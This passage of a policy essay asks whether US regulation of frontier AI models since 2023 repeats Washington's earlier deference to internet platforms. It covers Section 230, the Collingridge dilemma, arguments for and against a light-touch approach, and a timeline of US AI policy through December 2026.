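# Whether US frontier AI policy repeats the regulatory deference shown to internet platforms

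## Platform regulation before 2016 and AI policy since 2023

From about 2005 to 2016, the US government imposed few rules on large internet platforms, the online services that carry content or trade from their users. Google, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter were mostly left to govern themselves as they grew. Since 2023, the government has faced a comparable choice about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who work on AI policy disagree about what to learn from the earlier period. Some think the government is repeating a mistake. Others think the hands-off policy was right and should be repeated, and still others think the two industries differ too much for the comparison to help.

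### What counts as deference

Regulatory deference is a government's choice to leave an industry's conduct to the industry's own judgment when it could bind, sue or inspect it. The last clause matters. A government without the power to act is not deferring, and neither is a legislature whose members want a rule but cannot agree on one, yet from outside a missing rule looks the same whatever the cause. So a charge of deference needs some evidence of a refused opportunity, such as a veto, a stated policy of restraint or a case that an agency could have brought and did not. Six signs are open to observation:

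- Few binding duties: companies make promises where firms in other industries must obey statutes with penalties.
- Limits on other regulators: the federal government stops states from filling the gap it leaves.
- Protection from liability: people who suffer harm cannot sue, or lose early when they do.
- Weak enforcement: agencies have legal powers but open few cases or settle them cheaply.
- Close industry access: executives help to shape the policy that applies to them.
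- Little expertise in government: officials cannot check a company's technical claims and have to take them on trust.

Some of these signs prove little alone. Close access is normal even in heavily regulated industries. In *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, published in 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Michael Frank praised an aviation system in which manufacturers, airlines and regulators share anonymous incident reports through a nonprofit research organization. Limits on state law are also ambiguous. Congress is still regulating when it replaces fifty state rules with one strict federal rule, so these limits suggest deference only when little or nothing replaces the state rules.

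### The settlement for internet platforms

The policy of deference predates the platforms. On July 1, 1997, the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which 18 federal agencies produced under the presidential adviser Ira Magaziner. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. The administration argued that technology moved too fast for rules, which were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", and that officials should not assume that telephone, radio and television law fitted the internet. It therefore wanted governments to encourage self-regulation and, where they had to step in, to aim for a legal environment that was predictable, "minimalist", consistent and simple. In an unusually open statement of deference, Magaziner described the Framework as a commitment by government not to act, according to a law-firm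 newsletter of the time, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997).

The Framework still supported some legal rules. It called for strong copyright and patent protection, uniform contract law and action against fraud, and conceded that for electronic payments the market and self-regulation "alone may not fully address all issues". It was warier of the states. It opposed new taxes on internet commerce, asked states and localities to agree on a uniform approach before doing anything further, and counted inconsistent local tort laws (the rules under which injured people sue) among the costs to business. Clinton then told federal agencies to follow the principles in any future action on electronic commerce, as the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997) records.

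In 1996 Congress enacted the most durable part of US platform policy, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The victim of a libelous letter printed in a newspaper can sue both the writer and the paper, but if a user posts the same words on Facebook, the victim can generally sue only the user. Another clause protects services that take material down in good faith. The protection has exceptions, notably for federal crimes and intellectual property, but courts came to read it broadly.

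By 2016, Congress had passed privacy statutes for health records, financial data and information about young children, but no general law covering the other data platforms collected. It had also not made any agency specifically responsible for platforms, as the Federal Communications Commission is for broadcasters. The job fell to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. In practice, a company ran a greater risk by breaking its own privacy policy than by writing a permissive one.

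For a long time this arrangement was popular. In 2015, Frank reports, 74 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans thought that technology companies had a positive effect on the country. He dates the break to the 2016 election. By 2018, 64 percent of Republicans believed that social media platforms favored liberal views over conservative ones. The two polls asked different questions, so they can't show that approval fell, but they fit his account of what happened next. Democrats wanted to narrow Section 230 so that platforms would remove more harmful material, while Republicans wanted to narrow it because they thought platforms removed too much. Both parties now opposed the arrangement, but neither could replace it. 2016 is therefore a sensible end date for the platform era, even though the main statutes stayed in place, because they now survived through deadlock rather than consent.

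Frontier AI developers have had no comparable period of public goodwill. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent said that slowing AI development would be good (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

The older case is worth studying because early choices are hard to undo. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, uses the founding of the internet to show that early decisions about design and governance can fix a technology's path for decades. Section 230 is a good example, since Congress wrote it nearly a decade before the platform era began.

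### Who can act

Congress has the widest powers. It can put duties on companies, create and fund a regulator, decide who is liable for what, and displace state law (preemption). But it moves slowly, because a bill must pass both chambers and then get either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto.

A president can act quickly by executive order, but an order is weaker than a statute. It has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains. It also lasts only as long as Congress, the courts and later presidents let it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of an order that made federal contractors tell employees they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed it in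 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. An order also cannot by itself override a state statute, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Executive Order Establishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* explains. This is why President Trump's attack on state AI laws has relied on lawsuits, funding conditions and requests to Congress.

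Delegated power makes a large difference to what the executive branch can require of AI companies. Trump's June 2, 2026 order on frontier models created only a voluntary scheme. Ten days later the administration used export controls under authority that Congress had granted for other purposes, and Anthropic had to withdraw its two most powerful models.

Agencies work within existing statutes, and no federal statute puts any of them in charge of frontier models. The Commerce Department runs those export controls and also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under agreements with their developers. The Justice Department can sue states, and the FTC can pursue deceptive claims about AI as it would about anything else. States can legislate wherever federal law has not displaced them, and Bommasani and colleagues count hundreds of AI bills across a large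 majority of state legislatures in 2024. Courts can void an executive order, strike down a state law or make a developer pay damages, but only when someone brings a case.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* is the fullest single account of events up to June 2026, and most of the earlier entries below draw on it.

- July 2023: seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, give the Biden White House voluntary commitments on AI safety. Eight more follow in September.
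- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes S.B. 1047, a California bill with heavy duties for developers.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day in office.
- June 2025: the Commerce Department renames its AI Safety Institute CAISI.
- July 2025: Congress drops a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
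- July 23, 2025: the White House publishes its AI Action Plan, which opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation".
- September 2025: Newsom signs S.B. 53, under which large developers must publish safety frameworks.
- December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against "onerous" state AI laws, and New York's governor signs the RAISE Act on frontier models.
- January 9, 2026: the attorney general sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to JD Supra's *Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026).
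- March 2026: the White House asks Congress for a light-touch national law that would preempt state ones.
- April 2026: Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos, a model that can find software vulnerabilities by the thousand, and officials start to consider government review before release.
- May 5, 2026: news breaks that Google, Microsoft and xAI will let CAISI test models before release, as in the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).
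- June 2, 2026: Trump signs the voluntary order, with a review period of 30 days where an earlier version had 90, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).
- June 4, 2026: two House members, one from each party, release a draft bill that would preempt state laws on model development for three years, as described in Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.
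- June 12, 2026: the government bars foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic pulls both from the market.
- June 25, 2026: a report emerges that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is waiting for government approval, which Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes as proof that Anthropic was no special case.
- July 23, 2026: House members of both parties introduce the FRONTIER Act, with audits and incident reports for the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
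- August 2026: the administration reportedly completes its voluntary framework but keeps the text private, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.
- September 29, 2026: Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety promises.
- October 4, 2026: Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*.
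- November 3, 2026: Democrats win control of the next Congress in the midterm elections.
- December 3, 2026: the White House announces dates for the accord's promises, starting with outside auditors by December 31.

### Two administrations, one Congress and fifty states

A single description of US AI policy will usually be wrong about some policymakers. In September 2025, the White House opposed state regulation of AI while California was enacting some. The contrast between Biden's and Trump's policies is also less clear than it looks. Biden's order is no longer in force, and Trump's June order disclaims any mandatory licensing. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that Trump's order is a stronger basis for reviewing models, because it provides for a government benchmark for determining when a model has become dangerous.

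The Trump administration's approach has also changed. In March 2026 it was asking Congress for light rules and an end to state ones, which is close to the Clinton position of 1997 but with a stronger push for preemption. By June, Axios' *AI+ Government* was describing "a shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. The sociologist Alondra Nelson had noticed some of this earlier. *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2026) quotes her view that the administration had offered "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement", through trade restrictions, industrial policy, immigration controls and preemption. A review limited to statutes and formal rules would miss these.

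In September, Washington returned to the language of self-regulation it had used in 1997. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets the accord as making self-regulation the government's formal response to a run of AI safety failures, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The one-page text leaves room for future laws. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who chairs the new task force, may also let the industry set up its own standards body, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a roadmap for technical controls by the end of the year, and minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. These deadlines make the promises easier to check, but the pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline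 for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Congress has debated AI regulation more than it has enacted it. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bills have become much stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three under consideration on December 4, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a federal power to block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, whereas a June draft would have suspended state laws on model development for three years. The strictest of the three, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

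## The case that Washington is repeating its mistake

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened a series of Senate hearings meant to write rules for AI on May 16, 2023. He said Congress had faced the same choice over social media and "failed to seize that moment", which left children exposed to predators and toxic content. Congress now had an obligation, he said, to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real". In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he also names Section 230 as a mistake not to repeat. At a later hearing, he said the error over social media was "to delay and disregard the danger", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

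Others were already saying much the same. Two weeks before the hearing, Lina Khan (2023), then chair of the FTC, wrote in *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How* that the path of the big platforms "was not inevitable" and that policy choices had shaped it. Carlton and Neikrie (2023) warned in *To Move Forward with AI* of a "narrow window" before AI products became too entangled with the economy and politics for anyone to hold their makers to account. They noted that many of the companies were the same ones behind the platforms, with the same incentives. Some critics had worked for those companies. Evins (2025) drew on his jobs at Twitter and Meta, where he had been head of public policy, and concluded in *I had a front-row seat to the social media revolution* that "we're doing it again".

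The most recent collective statement is a letter to Senate leaders dated September 16, 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Twenty organizations signed it, ranging from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies. Citing a summer of incidents involving AI agents, they wrote that technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules" on safety. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The camp is smaller than the list of signatories suggests, because Brad Carson, a former congressman who has made the most detailed version of the argument, runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Neikrie worked for Issue One, another signatory.

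Put together, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Lenient early rules let products and business models become entrenched.
2. The companies that profit from them gain the power to block later rules.
3. The harms become plain only when correcting them has become costly.
4. AI policy since 2023 shows the same early signs.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Much of this case rests on an idea that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, a society has to foresee them while it can still change the technology, which Collingridge thought was rarely possible. At first a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma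 of control*).

His example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could have predicted smog or the problem of lead in gasoline. Decades later the damage was obvious, and change was very hard. Collingridge attributed this to interdependence: other technologies develop around a successful one, so changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds a political cause, since the technology attracts people and firms with an interest in its survival. In Collingridge's account, as Genus and Stirling report it, competition can make things worse because rivals race to perfect one design and stop looking for others.

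The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed, while acting too soon may entrench measures that do not work. The dilemma is at least as much a warning about regulating in ignorance as a reason to regulate early, though people often cite it for the latter. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives an example of the danger in acting too soon. Some rules for frontier models assumed that new capabilities would keep coming from ever larger initial training runs, and those rules govern badly if capabilities start to come from elsewhere.

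Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can find a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. The philosopher Marvin Croy thought this incomplete. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), he pointed out that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can say how much to spend without some forecast of the likely harm. He also argued that effects can be more or less predictable, so the choice is not between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The effects of the electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to predict than those of the car in 1908, because people had lived with cars for most of a century.

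The best defense of the platform comparison is that, if AI companies resemble platforms, policymakers today know much more than their predecessors did in 2005. In Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders list five features of social media that did damage (advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly), find all five in AI, and write that "this time, we know it's all coming". That seems right for a chatbot that slips paid recommendations into its advice, or an assistant that knows its user so well that switching isn't worthwhile. But experience with platforms helps policymakers foresee only the harms that platforms also caused. The history of Facebook is little help in predicting what attackers could do with a model like Anthropic's Mythos, and the September letter is mostly about dangers of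 that kind.

### Acting too late and acting too early

Blumenthal complains that Congress did nothing about platforms, while Carson argues that it legislated for an industry it could not yet understand. He made this argument in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on March 18, 2026, published as *Learning From Section 230*. When Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, 16 percent of Americans had internet access, Google did not exist and Facebook was eight years away.

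He calls Section 230 a "meta-law", a law that settles who will govern an industry but not how. In his account, it stopped courts from working out, case by case, when a platform should answer for harm. It also left legislatures stuck, because federal law overrode state attempts and amending Section 230 required a consensus in Congress that almost never formed. "The first meta-law often becomes the last major law", he told the senators, because it decides who has the power to resist later corrections. He saw the same error in proposals to displace state AI laws without replacing them with a federal system. An earlier article, *A New Section 230* (Carson, 2025), similarly argues that if an industry grows powerful in a "low-accountability environment", the political will to deal with its harms later never appears.

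The two complaints lead to different verdicts on the present. As of December 2026 Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so by Blumenthal's standard it is failing again. But it has not enacted a moratorium on state AI laws or given developers a general immunity, so the mistake Carson warned about has not happened. Carson's complaint also fits Collingridge better, because later policymakers could adjust the remedies he proposed, such as standards that agencies can revise and compulsory insurance priced by risk, without first repealing a statute.

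### Whether lenient rules caused the harms

The best-documented case of early choices becoming fixed is the internet's security. Bommasani and colleagues trace its flaws to protocols written for a small, trusted community when the internet was still a government project. Researchers were warning about computer security by 1976. In 1988 the Morris worm, a graduate student's runaway program, compromised between 5 and 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. The government prosecuted the student but did not fix the underlying weaknesses, which remained when the network became commercial. This case has little to do with deference to companies, because the design became fixed under public ownership.

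The platforms' most important choice was to rely on advertising, which Schneier and Sanders concede came about "more by accident than anything else". Early websites had no easy way to take tiny payments, and users expected sites to be free. Washington did not choose that model. At most, weak privacy law let companies refine it into the tracking that Khan objected to. Khan also mentions that the FTC later found reason to believe that several of the companies had broken the law. If they had, part of the problem was enforcement.

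A better test would compare the United States with places that had different rules. Europe is little use for comparing liability rules, because it soon adopted a similar shield, as Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) recall in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*. Its privacy rules did diverge from American ones. According to Sanders and Schneier (2025) in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, American companies now go to great lengths to limit data collection and obtain consent, but only for users in the European Union. These companies behave differently where a law binds them, which is fairly good evidence that deference explains how they treat Americans' data.

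The record is much weaker evidence about mental health, disinformation or political hostility. Those harms depend heavily on how people use the products, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the effect of smartphones and social media on adolescents as an example of risks that are hard to foresee and to control. Many countries without Section 230 are now banning children from social media, so American law can't fully explain the harms there. It probably still matters, since the largest platforms grew up under it before they spread abroad. At most, the record shows that deference removed a possible check on these harms, and it is unknown whether that check would have worked.

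### Whether correction came too late

Congress has mostly failed to correct its deference to platforms. At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Durbin said that the abuse of children on social media had gone almost two decades without attention. His committee had just unanimously approved four bills on it. The Senate later passed a separate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, but House leaders did not take it up, as Senator Richard Blumenthal's office complains in *Blumenthal & Experts Discuss House Leadership Inaction & Big Tech Lies*. The country still has no comprehensive privacy law. Sanders and Schneier count only one act of Congress designed to substantially rein in the social and political effects of platforms, the TikTok ban, and say that Congress no longer seems to acknowledge that law.

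This account blames entrenched companies, and Schneier and Sanders say the largest firms use their wealth to block any meaningful law. But the partisan split over Section 230 would have produced deadlock even without lobbying, and Durbin offered a third explanation, that the Senate's founders meant it to "slow things down". A bill that nearly every senator supported failed when the House did not act on it. That failure is better evidence of blocking than the failure to amend Section 230, on which the parties disagreed, but it does not by itself prove that lobbying was the reason.

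Industry can also gain influence through information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) reviews research arguing that AI firms, like tobacco and oil companies before them, fund academic work and concentrate control over the resources independent researchers need. Its own count of the evidence cited in public comments to federal agencies is a little more reassuring, since commenters from universities, government and civil society cited more research and law than industry commenters did.

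Some correction has come from outside Congress, about thirty years after the 1996 act. Schonander and MacCarthy list bans on children's accounts abroad, a recent ruling by the EU's top court that narrows the European liability shield, and American cases that get around Section 230 by treating an addictive design as a defective product. Several states have also restricted minors' access. These steps weaken Carson's claim that the political will never appears.

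The longer history of risk regulation is also more encouraging than Collingridge was. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews forty years of pollution, aviation and nuclear power and finds that "control does catch up". Advocates of regulation tend to lose the first round or two, then win as the damage grows and the remedies get cheaper. But the successes mostly involved physical hazards that scientists understood or a few facilities that were easy to supervise. The article places AI in a harder group, technologies so loosely defined that rules tend to miss their target. It also counts a late correction as a success only if nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime. The signers of the September letter believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so for them a thirty-year delay would be no better than failure.

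The claim that harms become clear too late applies less to AI than to platforms. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research finding that many risks of generative AI appeared only after wide deployment. But Blumenthal could already list voice-cloning fraud and the harassment of women in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, and by September 2025 parents were telling senators about children who had harmed or killed themselves after using chatbots. Because this evidence emerged so quickly, lawmakers can't easily justify waiting on the grounds that the harms are unknown.

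Opponents of early rules have tended to ask for more evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites Governor Newsom, who called for rules rooted in "science and fact" when he vetoed S.B. 1047, and compares similar appeals with a cancer doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965 and a paper against climate action in 1990. It argues that companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to publish it, so the first rules should bring it out, though it does not accuse everyone who asks for evidence of stalling. Such rules are also a sensible answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because they are easy to reverse if the danger turns out to be small.

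### The same posture and the same outcome

People who say Washington is repeating its mistake often don't separate the claim that it has treated AI developers the way it treated internet platforms, which can be checked against the record, from the forecast that the results will be the same.

Washington's posture toward AI most closely resembled its earlier deference to internet platforms in March 2026, when Carson testified and the White House sent Congress its light-touch proposal. A month earlier, Bengio and colleagues had reported that most AI risk management was still voluntary, although at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week and AI had spread faster than the personal computer. The companies' 2023 promises and the September 2026 accord fit the same pattern.

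Other facts do not fit the charge that Washington is repeating its mistake. Lawyers generally agree that Section 230 does not cover what a company's own model writes, and Schonander and MacCarthy report defamation and wrongful-death suits against AI companies, one of which has led to a settlement. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic was also far from deferential. Schonander and MacCarthy, who warn against repeating the Section 230 mistake, thought the order arbitrary and wanted Congress to tighten the law behind it. Since June, the charge has been strongest on privacy and consumer protection, where Congress has changed little, and weakest on national security.

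The forecast could be wrong even if Washington's posture were identical. Bommasani and colleagues, who think early action matters, note that developers can test frontier models in isolation and have more control over deployment than the internet's designers had. A company can also withdraw a model, as Anthropic did in June, whereas no one could have recalled the internet's protocols. A different posture could also lead to a similar outcome. The government could strictly limit which foreigners can use a model and still leave Americans with assistants that keep their data and are hard to leave, which is close to how the platform era turned out.

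It will soon be easier to judge whether AI companies can already block popular legislation. Any bill that this Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress.

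## The case for repeating the light touch

Adam Thierer, who studies technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees the history that troubles Blumenthal as a success worth copying. In March 2024, at the hearing *White House Overreach on AI*, he told a House subcommittee that Congress and the Clinton administration had let digital technologies be "born free". As a result, he said, 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American, while it was hard to name any from Europe. He asked Congress to take the same light-touch approach to AI, acting against proven harms under existing law and avoiding new rules made in advance.

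Thierer wants federal agencies to apply existing law to AI, judging what a system does rather than how its developer built it. He counts 436 federal departments, many of which already apply product recalls, civil rights law and consumer protection to algorithms. In testimony for *AI at a Crossroads* in September 2025, he proposed that CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, should oversee the safety of frontier models, with more money and authority if necessary. He was also open to new federal transparency rules. He objects to rules that treat a developer as "guilty until proven innocent" and to states writing their own AI rules.

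Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, made the causal claim more bluntly in May 2025, when he said that America led the world in developing the internet as a "direct result" of Clinton-era decisions, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. By September he was calling the policy "a playbook that works", in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Will AI's Future be American?*. His own bill, the SANDBOX Act, departs slightly from that playbook. The committee's *Sen. Cruz* says the bill would help AI developers get around outdated federal rules, but IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control* notes that the internet of the 1990s never had a formal regulatory sandbox.

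The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, disputes the argument that AI regulation should learn from social media. In *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?*, it asks what a better online world would have looked like, given that people disagree about whether platforms remove too much or too little. ITIF doubts that Congress, which still can't agree on a privacy law, could have written good rules twenty years ago, when it knew less. Even well-meant rules can backfire, and ITIF cites a law against online sex trafficking that put sex workers in danger.

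This is a fair objection to anyone who assumes that early regulation would have helped. But if nobody can say how platforms would have developed under other rules, it is unclear whether the light touch made them succeed. ITIF also concedes that Congress should have passed a national privacy law years ago.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes the scholarly case for repeating the light touch. He finds the same cycle of wonder, fear and legislation in the history of novels, comic books, film, radio and video games. He argues that lawmakers who act during the fearful stage lack the detailed knowledge they need, and that the largest companies, being the best organized, tend to shape the resulting laws. Agencies then find their rules hard to update. He would rely instead on the general law of injury, contract and crime, which judges can extend to new technology case by case.

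### How law helped Silicon Valley

Cruz and Thierer mostly assert that policy caused American success, while Anupam Chander, then a law professor at the University of California, Davis, tried to show how. In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), he asks the reader to imagine investors in 2005 looking at a start-up that lets people share text, photos and videos. It has millions of users and is losing money. If courts could hold it responsible for every libel and pirated clip, the investors might lose everything to damages and legal fees. A judge might also order it to check all its content, which it could not afford to do.

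Early online services faced a real risk of being held liable for what their users posted. In 1995 a New York court held that one of them, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it had advertised its editorial control over the site. Congress undid that ruling a year later with Section 230. Courts then extended the protection to services that knew about a harmful post and left it up, although a bookstore in that position could be liable. In 1998 Congress gave platforms weaker protection against copyright claims. With no general privacy law, platforms were also free to exploit what they learned about their users.

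Companies abroad had less legal freedom. Google and Yahoo kept their search servers outside Japan because they worried that search engines might be illegal under Japanese copyright law. In 2006 Facebook introduced its News Feed, which broadcast users' activity to their friends, without asking users to opt in. Chander doubts that a European company could have done this, because EU law required "unambiguous" consent before automated processing of personal data.

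In his neatest example, the United States is the strict country. Netflix connected its service to Facebook in 44 of the 45 countries where it operated. The exception was the United States, where a 1988 law on video rental records set damages of at least $2,500 per violation and Netflix had about 20 million subscribers. That narrow statute stopped two very large companies from offering a product. But the case is weak evidence about dominance, because Netflix was still the world's most popular internet movie service.

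David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230 Protections* (2026) that getting a lawsuit dismissed early typically costs $15,000 to $40,000, while litigating a case fully can cost hundreds of thousands. He also cites a 2019 study by Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, who found that 28 percent of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with just under 8 percent of digital music start-ups, which had only weaker protection from copyright suits. That comparison is shaky because music start-ups also had to buy licenses from a handful of record companies, so liability law can't explain the whole gap. The study was also co-published by NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies.

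Chander, whose research Google helped to fund, acknowledges that there was "a price to be paid". Someone in Berlin posted a fake dating profile of the actress Christianne Carafano that included her home address, and Section 230 blocked her suit against the dating site. He compares such cases with nineteenth-century legal changes that subsidized industry at the expense of the people it injured.

Chander's account also creates a problem for people who cite the 1990s as a model of restraint. Congress passed six internet statutes between 1996 and 2000, and Chander calls the result "a cobbled industrial policy". He argues that platforms flourished because Congress exempted them from general tort law, which Dickinson wants to rely on for AI. Thierer, too, would leave unforeseen harms to the courts. Inserra instead suggests that policymakers consider a framework like Section 230 for AI, which is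 closer to what platforms got. Advocates of a light touch therefore agree that the 1990s approach worked but disagree about which part of it to repeat. If Congress does nothing, AI developers will have less protection from lawsuits than platforms had, since Section 230 probably does not cover their models' output.

### Bradford's reply

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, accepts that Europe is far behind but denies that digital regulation is the reason. *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024) reports that European companies account for less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies for 73 percent.

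Bradford's simplest evidence is the timing. Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004. Europe regulated the digital economy only lightly until 2010, when the European Commission opened its first antitrust investigation of Google, yet no European equivalent of either company appeared in those years. Europe's 1995 privacy directive was less protective than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that replaced it, and from 2000 Europe had a liability shield that Bradford thinks closely resembled Section 230.

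This refutes the popular claim that the GDPR and later laws stifled European technology. It is a weaker objection to Chander's argument, which was about the earlier laws. Under those laws, a service generally lost its protection from liability if it knew that material was illegal and failed to act, while Section 230 had no such condition. The consent rule that he thinks would have stopped a European News Feed was also already in force.

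Bradford attributes most of the gap to four other causes. One is that the European market is fragmented, with 24 official languages and 27 countries that often apply even common rules differently. Amazon could sell the same English-language books across the United States, whereas a Danish ticketing company told a reporter that its entire home market was half the size of London. In 2015, only 4 percent of the digital services that people in the EU used came from another member country. Margrethe Vestager, then a senior EU official, cited the lack of a full single market as one reason Europe had no Facebook.

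Capital is the next cause. European start-ups have depended heavily on banks, which are risk-averse. American venture capital funds draw on university endowments and on pension funds, which gained more freedom to buy risky assets in the late 1970s. European companies can often raise their first money at home, but the ratio of European to American venture funding falls by about half in the later rounds that pay for rapid growth. Bradford also blames bankruptcy laws that discourage founders from taking risks by punishing failure, and the lack of an immigration policy designed to attract foreign talent.

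Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, gave Congress a similar list for AI in June 2025. It includes research funding, a skilled workforce, competitive markets and California's ban on noncompete agreements, which lets employees leave to start rival companies (*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2025).

These explanations are plausible, but Bradford admits it is hard to measure how much each contributes. Several also concern regulation, though not of technology, and a free-market economist could readily blame pension rules, bankruptcy law and conflicting national requirements for Europe's troubles. Her point that one EU law is easier for a start-up than 27 national ones is close to Thierer's complaint about American states, though she is defending regulation, which he resists.

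Chander's evidence still supports the modest claim that protection from lawsuits probably helped American start-ups that carried other people's posts raise money and grow. It doesn't follow that a privacy law would have ruined them, or that a duty to report safety incidents would ruin a frontier developer. A developer that can raise billions of dollars is in a very different position from the cash-starved start-up Chander describes. Bradford thought in 2024 that it was too early to judge how AI rules affect innovation. CERRE's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026) records that Europeans are still arguing about how regulation in general affects innovation.

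### The light touch as government policy

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, and signed his own three days later. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order, suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with a new goal of "global AI dominance", and produce an action plan within 180 days. The immediate effect on developers was small, because Biden had put few binding duties on them beyond reporting on their most powerful models.

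Vice President JD Vance made this argument in February at an international AI summit in Paris. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, he blamed the EU's late entry into the AI race on its digital rules and urged it to follow the American approach. Like Dickinson, he was suspicious of large companies that ask for safety rules, and he wanted governments to check whether such rules would benefit the public or the company. He still saw some roles for government, such as keeping American AI and chips from adversaries.

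The AI Action Plan followed on July 23, 2025. One of its three signatories was David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as Trump's AI adviser, who said on its release that the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and technological power. AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", in a line that the Cato Institute quotes with approval. The Plan contains three main instructions on regulation:

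- Agencies are to identify rules that needlessly hinder AI and then revise or repeal them.
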